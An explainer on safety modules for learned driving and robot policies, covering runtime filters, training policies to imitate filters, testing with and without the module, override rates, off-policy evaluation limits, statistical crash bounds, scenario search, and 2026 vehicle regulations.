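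A policy trained to imitate safe behaviour can still act unsafely. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a robot-arm policy fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations and found safety violations in 52.6% of episodes without a runtime check and 6.1% with one. The share of episodes in which the arm completed its task safely barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%, so the check mostly turned unsafe failures into safe ones.

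### Teaching the policy what the module knows

Developers may want a policy that works without its filter because a filter can be unreliable and takes time to run. Yang and colleagues built such a policy for a humanoid robot, whose noisy position estimates make a runtime filter unreliable. In the Berkeley study, the central filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, a third of the time available.

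Penalising overrides worked for Yang and colleagues' single robot but not for teams. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied CBF-RL to teams of three robots that observed only their surroundings, they collided in up to 44% of episodes without the filter. With four obstacles, the robots rarely reached their goals because almost every route passed close enough to something to be penalised.

Gadipudi and colleagues instead use a program to generate states in which robots are close to an obstacle or each other and moving closer. The filter computes a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to imitate that action. No robot has to drive into these situations, so training stays free of collisions. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after the researchers removed the filter.

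| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic and filter queries | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL and filter queries | 0% | 7.0% |
| Filter queries only | 0% | 2.0% |

The queries account for nearly all of the improvement. With 16 robots, training on the queries alone was the safest option, but 92.6% of robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when the queries were combined with IQL. The trained policies also controlled small quadrotors without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

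The researchers prove how imitation errors affect safety for robots that control their velocity directly. Let h be the distance to an obstacle beyond a safety margin. The filter lets h shrink by at most αh per second, so a robot must slow down as it gets closer. If the policy exceeds this rate by ν, then after a time step Δt

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(now) − Δt · ν

The factor in front of h(now) makes earlier errors fade, so they don't build up over a long trip. If the robot starts outside the margin and ν never exceeds ν_max, h never falls below −ν_max/α. For example, with α = 2 per second and a margin of 10 cm, errors of less than 0.2 m/s can't cause a collision.

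A network's errors vary, so the researchers also bound the probability of a collision with one obstacle at any step:

C · (average of ν²) / (α · margin)²

Here C is a coverage ratio like the one for driving logs. It limits how much more often the deployed robots visit any set of states than the program queried that set. Being able to choose the queried states is a great advantage over a fixed log, but C is still infinite if the queries leave out a situation that the robots get into. The bound can also be loose. With C = 5 and a typical error of 0.02 m/s, it comes to 5% per step in the example above, which is useless for a trip of a thousand steps. For robots with momentum, which are more like cars, the guarantee on h has an extra term that can use up most of the margin, so the group relies on experiments for those robots.

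The method would suit the Freiburg setup. A program could place a follower at every distance and speed in the left lane, run the safety module's gap check on each scene, and lower the Q-value of changing left wherever the check fails. That would correct the inflated estimate of 9.6 in the tight gap without any crashes. None of these studies has tried the method on lane changes.

### Altering or replacing the module

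A stricter module mostly causes delay. If the policy learned with a required gap of 38.6 m and the new module requires 50.6 m, the policy still requests lane changes into 45 m gaps, because it estimates their value at 9.74, and it stays stuck when the module blocks them. A looser module is more dangerous because loosening the rule amounts to removing part of the module. If the new module requires only 25 m, it carries out requests for gaps between 25 and 38.6 m that the old module blocked, and the log contains hardly any executed lane changes into such gaps.

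A policy that is still learning can adjust to a new safety module. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward dropped when the researchers first updated the shield, and recovered as the policy adapted. The reward of a policy trained offline would stay at the lower level until someone retrained it.

A learned filter that replaces a hand-written safety module can also have blind spots. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a robot on a transport task was safe in 57.8% of runs without a filter, 18.2% with a fixed filter trained offline, and 80.2% with a filter that kept learning from the current policy. On a gathering task, the fixed filter reduced the share of safe runs from 45.5% to 27.3%. *FAITH* (2026) guards against such gaps by keeping old unsafe and borderline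 transitions in the filter's training data, where examples of danger would otherwise become rarer as the policy improved.

### The case for keeping the module on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) gives the strongest theoretical argument for keeping the safety module permanently. It defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. It proves that a policy trained through such a filter to within ε of the best possible return is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it drives with the same filter. Leaving safety to a perfect filter therefore doesn't reduce the performance that a safe policy can reach.

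The proof requires every trip to start in a safe state and the environment's behaviour to stay the same. SUMO's safety module is not perfect, since it blocks some harmless lane changes and allows very close cut-ins. Oh et al. tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and the robot had no safety violations during training. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with either of two methods that trained without a filter.

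*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. The Munich results suggest that a mismatch matters less when a developer adds a module than when one removes it. With the module added after training, Krasowski and colleagues' policies had no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two policies trained with it. Even a poor policy can benefit. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy hit the road boundary between 7 and 29 times per run without a filter, depending on the scenario, and never with one. Road boundaries are easier to avoid than other drivers, though, because they don't move.

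The Munich layer is a formally verified module, meaning that a collision caused by the car is impossible if the module's assumptions hold. It checks each possible manoeuvre in four steps:

1. It computes every place that each surrounding vehicle could reach within the planning horizon of up to 2.7 seconds, given physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on driving backwards.
2. It generates many paths for the manoeuvre and discards those the car can't physically follow.
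3. It adds full braking to the end of each path, to check that the car could still get to safety afterwards.
4. It allows the manoeuvre only if one of these paths stays clear of all the places the other vehicles could reach.

If no manoeuvre passes, a verified cruise controller takes over and keeps a safe distance in the current lane. SUMO's gap check, by contrast, compares two stopping distances and has no fallback for when every option fails.

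This protection made the policies less likely to reach the goal and slower to train. Policies trained and tested with the layer reached the goal in 75% to 88% of scenarios, compared with 95% to 97% for those trained and tested without it. In dense traffic, avoiding everywhere that other vehicles could reach leaves little room to drive. Each training step also took about 49 times as long with the layer, but the policies needed only a third as many steps, so training took 16 times as long overall.

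### What a module cannot guarantee

A verified module is reliable only if its assumptions about other drivers hold. To calculate a safe distance, Krasowski and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s². A car at 24 m/s behind one at 18 m/s then needs a gap of 18.6 m, less than half of what SUMO requires in the Freiburg setup. If rain reduces both cars' braking by 30%, the required gap rises to 23.3 m, so a 20 m gap that is safe on a dry road becomes too short. Assuming weaker braking in all weather would fix this but block more lane changes in good weather.

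Simple rules depend on stronger assumptions. Makantasis and colleagues assume that no car on the motorway stops suddenly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule that requires a minimum gap based on the current relative speed. In a simulation where other cars changed lanes at random, the policy still had collisions, and it had more in heavier traffic. The number fell considerably when Baheri and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next few states and penalised the policy for any predicted violation, but they consider even one collision unacceptable.

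Perception errors can lead the module to allow unsafe lane changes even when its assumptions are correct. In the Freiburg setup, a car at 18 m/s must leave 38.6 m to a follower at 24 m/s, but about 50 m to one at 26 m/s. If the sensors measure the follower's speed as 24 m/s when it is 26 m/s, the module allows a lane change into a gap that is almost 12 m too short. A 10% error in the distance matters less, since it hides a shortfall of about 3.5 m. Delays also make the gap look larger than it is. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a follower closing at 6 m/s is 1.8 m nearer than it appears. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them in CARLA.

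Sometimes no available action is safe. Suppose a car at 15 m/s cuts in 8 m ahead of the learning car, which is travelling at 24 m/s with vehicles on both sides. Braking at 4.5 m/s², the Freiburg limit, takes 2 seconds to match the other car's speed. The gap shrinks by 9 m in that time, so the cars collide even if the learning car reacts at once. The Freiburg module responds to any unsafe lane change by keeping the lane, which does not prevent this collision. With the braking that Krasowski and colleagues assume, the gap would shrink by only 6.4 m, including the reaction time, and the car would avoid the crash. The fallback controller therefore needs access to full braking, even if the car never uses it in ordinary driving.

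## Testing the policy and judging the evidence

When a safety module is on, a policy that requests dangerous lane changes can finish every test without a collision. A tester therefore has to measure what the policy requests as well as what the car does. This is easy in a simulator, because the tester can rerun the same traffic and change only the module.

### The test procedure

1. Choose the scenarios and save each one's random seed, starting positions and driver types, so that every run starts identically. Leave out any scenario used in training or in choosing between policies. Include denser traffic than the log contains and scripted emergencies, such as a car ahead braking to a stop.
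2. Run the policy with the module that the car will use. In SUMO, use lane-change mode 512.
3. Run the same scenarios with the module off (mode 0), in simulation only. The speed checks can stay on, because the Freiburg policy doesn't control speed. The test program should still calculate the gap check at each decision, so that it can count the requests the module would have blocked.
4. Run the scenarios again with a different module. One option is SUMO's parameter lcAssertive, which divides the required gap. A value of 1.5 reduces the 38.6 m in the earlier example to 25.7 m.
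5. Run the logging controller and a car that never changes lanes, for comparison.
6. Sort the blocked requests into the bins of the data audit, starting with the bins in which the log has no executed lane change.

Two runs of a scenario match only until the car first behaves differently, because the other drivers then react to it. The tester should therefore compare whole scenarios instead of single time steps. Suppose policy A crashes in eight scenarios that policy B completes, and B crashes in two that A completes. Two equally safe policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so ten such scenarios are too few to choose between them.

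Each run should record the override rate, collisions, near misses and the lowest time to collision in each encounter. SUMO can write time to collision, headway and braking to a file. Its lane-change output lists the actual and required gaps, but only for lane changes that take place, so the test program has to log blocked requests itself. A scenario should end at the first physical contact so that SUMO doesn't teleport vehicles.

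Time to collision misses some dangerous situations. If a car at 18 m/s cuts in 1 m ahead of one at 15 m/s, the gap grows, so the time to collision is infinite. SUMO's gap check allows this, but a real driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the front car if it braked hard. Recording the distance between the cars, or distance headway, catches such cases. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of both measures on recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on UN vehicle rules, distance headway scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

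### What the override rate shows

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions. The next table uses invented numbers to compare policy A, the current version, with policy B, a retrained one. Each policy drove 260 ten-minute scenarios with each module, or about 43 hours and 78,000 decisions per module if no scenario ended early. A dangerous request is one that fails the normal module's gap check, whichever module was active.

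| Policy and module (invented data) | Dangerous requests per 1,000 decisions | Scenarios with a collision | Near misses per hour | Lane changes per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal module | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 61 | 21.3 m/s |
| A, looser module | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 62 | 21.3 m/s |
| A, no module | 1.0 | 5 | 0.7 | 62 | 21.4 m/s |
| B, normal module | 15 | 0 | 0.2 | 74 | 21.8 m/s |
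| B, looser module | 11 | 2 | 0.9 | 80 | 21.9 m/s |
| B, no module | 7 | 71 | 6.5 | 86 | 22.0 m/s |

Without a safety module, B crashes in 27% of scenarios and A in 2%. With the normal module, B looks better because it drives faster, has no collisions and has as few near misses as A. Only its override rate, ten times A's, is a sign of the danger. The rate of dangerous requests is lower without a module because a car that has changed lanes doesn't need to repeat its request, as a blocked car often does.

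The difference matters even if nobody switches the module off. At 1,800 decisions an hour, A makes 2.7 dangerous requests an hour and B makes 27. If sensor errors let one in 1,000 through, A makes an unsafe lane change about every 370 hours and B about every 37 hours.

Overrides are also common enough to measure. If each of policy A's 117 overrides came from a separate encounter, they give its override rate to within about 18%, with 95% confidence. There were no collisions in the same 43 hours, which shows only that A and its module crash less than about once every 14 hours.

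A low override rate doesn't prove that a policy is safe, since a car that never leaves its lane has a rate of zero. The rate also rises when the module becomes stricter, and it counts overrides of harmless requests. Testers should break the rate down by cause and report it with the number of completed lane changes.

The audit bins help explain a high rate. If most of B's blocked requests were for gaps only a metre or two too short, the policy would have learned the rule slightly wrong. If 900 of the 1,170 were for gaps under 20 m, where the log has no executed lane changes, the policy would be extrapolating from safer gaps. More of the same data might fix the small error but not the extrapolation, which needs one of the remedies described earlier, such as simulated crashes or queries to the module.

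### Why the log can't settle the question

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from another policy's recordings. It would save a developer from having to run the new policy at all. A standard method is importance weighting, the importance sampling described earlier. For a single decision, it multiplies the recorded reward by

w = π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s)

A deterministic controller always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose it keeps its lane when a faster car is close behind in the left lane, and earns a reward of 0.625. The new policy changes left in 10% of such cases, and each change causes a crash with a reward of −10. The new policy's true average reward for this decision is 0.9 × 0.625 − 0.1 × 10, or about −0.44.

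The log contains only lane keeping, with a weight of 0.9 / 1, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.56. The weight for changing left would have a zero in the denominator, but the program never calculates it because the log contains no left lane changes. The estimate therefore leaves out the crashes, and no error message appears.

A tester can detect this by averaging the weights, which should give 1. Here the average is 0.9, so the log has no data on 10% of the new policy's choices. If the reward for those choices could be anything from −10 to 1, the true value lies between −0.44 and 0.66. Only new driving can narrow that range. If the new policy always changed left here, every weight would be zero and the log would contain no information about that policy.

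The Freiburg controller was not deterministic, so importance weighting can in principle be used to evaluate a new policy if the log stores the actions the controller requested. The result would describe a car with the safety module on. A log of executed actions also doesn't show what would have happened if the blocked lane changes had gone ahead.

Even a log of requests is too small to test a new policy over longer stretches of driving. If the controller chose among its three actions with equal probability, a stretch of ten decisions would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of matching a deterministic new policy. The 500,000 transitions make 50,000 such stretches, so on average fewer than one would match.

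Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by training a network to estimate the value of the new policy:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, π_new(s′)) ]

This is the Q-learning update with the new policy's action in place of the maximum. If the log lacks that action, the network extrapolates its value from other actions in the log. In the earlier tight-gap example, a policy that requests the unsafe left change gets the same inflated value of 9.6 in evaluation as in training. The two values agree because both are extrapolated from the same successful lane changes, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

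The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods by using importance weights to correct the fitted value's errors on recorded actions. For one decision, it adds w · (r − Q(s, a)) to the fitted value of the new policy. Unrecorded actions provide no correction, so their original estimates remain. These methods can help a developer compare policies that keep to recorded actions, but they can't show that an unrecorded manoeuvre is safe.

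### What zero accidents can prove

The main DeepSet-Q dataset covers 500,000 steps of 2 seconds, or 278 hours. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still produce an accident-free log 5% of the time is

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For 278 hours, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.011 crashes per hour, or one crash per 93 hours. A single crash in the log would loosen the bound to one per 59 hours. The crash-free log is weak evidence of safety, and it applies only to the logging controller with its module in that simulated traffic. The learned policy makes different choices, so it needs its own test hours.

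If a policy completes n independent scenarios without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, the probability of a crash in each scenario, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Huegle and colleagues tested DeepSet-Q in 260 scenarios on three lanes, with 20 scenarios at each of 13 traffic densities. If the scenarios were independent and none ended in a crash, the bound is about 1.15% for the whole test and 14% for the densest traffic alone.

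Repeating the training ten times doesn't tighten these bounds for any one policy, because each run produces a different policy and all of them are tested on the same scenarios. The scenarios also use the same simulator and pool of 100 simulated drivers, so an error in how those drivers behave would affect every scenario.

Both bounds also depend on an assumption that the papers don't confirm. Huegle and colleagues report DeepSet-Q's speed-based return but no collision counts for either the recordings or the tests. Their Graph-Q study reports results in the same way. Anyone repeating the work should count collisions before using these figures.

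*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives a far lower indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, about 108,000 times the length of the Freiburg dataset. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them, and in practice they need more evidence than an accident-free record.

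### Searching for rare failures

Random scenarios are mostly uneventful, so scenario search adjusts the traffic to make the policy fail. For the Freiburg car, a program could vary the follower's distance and speed and the moment when the leader brakes. It would record the smallest gap in each run, then try new values near those that brought the cars closest. The search can be run without the safety module to find the policy's own mistakes, and again with it to find failures of the combined system.

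A search finds failures but doesn't show how often they would occur. The tester can recover the frequency with importance weighting. Suppose the lead car brakes at the worst moment in one of 100,000 ordinary scenarios, and the policy crashes in 20% of the scenarios where this happens. Random testing would produce an average of one crash per 500,000 scenarios. If the tester makes the lead car brake at that moment in half of all tests, one test in ten ends in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/2), or 0.00002. Multiplying the test crash rate of 0.1 by this weight gives the original rate of one in 500,000. The method works here because the tester chooses how often each event occurs in the tests and never sets the probability of a relevant event to zero.

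Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this principle in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and removed uncritical moments from the training data so that the drivers learned only from the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it. The method estimated the crash rate with 1,000 to 100,000 times less testing than ordinary driving would need.

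Such savings depend on estimating realistically how often each dangerous event occurs. If the leader brakes at the worst moment ten times as often as the tester assumes, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. A search also covers only the events its designers let it vary. A search that changed only the traffic density would miss the scripted emergency stop described earlier.

A search may also find crashes that no driver could avoid. The European regulation has a test for cut-ins that helps to separate these. For a car with seated and belted passengers, it requires the car to avoid the collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is above

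v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking, and 0.25 s allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s cuts in 8 m ahead of one at 24 m/s. The time to collision is 0.89 s, below the 1.0 s threshold, so the rule doesn't require the rear car to avoid this crash. With a gap of 10 m the time is 1.11 s, and the rule requires the rear car to avoid it. A car limited to the Freiburg braking of 4.5 m/s² would need 11.25 m, including the same delay, so it would fail. A better lane-changing policy couldn't fix this, because the cause is the speed controller's braking limit.

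### Standards and rules in 2026

Two international standards cover the problem most directly, though neither is law. One is ISO 21448, published in 2022, which concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, a policy might change lanes into a short gap because its data contained no failed lane changes. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under it, developers must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. The data audit and scenario search both serve this purpose.

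ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and covers training data in more detail. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. It treats a dataset as a product with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance, and calls for a reasoned argument that the AI system is safe enough. For a Freiburg-type log, the dataset's documentation should state which module settings were active, which action the log stores and which manoeuvres the module removed.

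The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual tests are credible and monitor vehicles in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that they must submit a safety case, which sets out safety claims and the arguments and evidence for them.

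There are two legal texts, and their status differs:

- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only through national rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each participating country has to implement it through its own process.
- UN Regulation No. 185 governs vehicle approvals in countries that recognise one another's. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do so, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

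The credibility requirement would be hard to meet with SUMO alone, because its simulated drivers try to avoid collisions and a low crash rate among them may not carry over to real roads. A developer would have to compare how simulated and real drivers react, particularly when a car cuts in. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists track and real-world tests alongside virtual ones, so simulation can supply only part of the evidence.

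UN experts are still discussing how to regulate training data. An earlier GlobalAutoRegs summary, *AI*, describes a proposal for a working group on the subject, on the grounds that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would cover data collection and use, model development, testing and later changes. It would regulate how a company works instead of setting technical tests for each product. Final drafts of further amendments to both UN texts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

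Another UN document on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again. This makes sense for offline policies because retraining on slightly different data can change which dangerous manoeuvres a policy selects. The developer should repeat all the tests after each retraining, including the runs without the safety module.

The EU regulation is already in force, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March. The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks, so a motorway lane-changing policy would fall under it only as part of such a vehicle. The 2022 text says the values used in critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed" in databases. A developer who tested only the gaps found in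 a Freiburg-type log would not meet this standard.

The same text lists the events that a vehicle must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and the start, end and abandonment of a lane change. The list does not include requests that the module blocks before the car begins to move. The required records are therefore not enough to calculate the override rate, and developers who want to monitor it on the road have to log blocked requests themselves.
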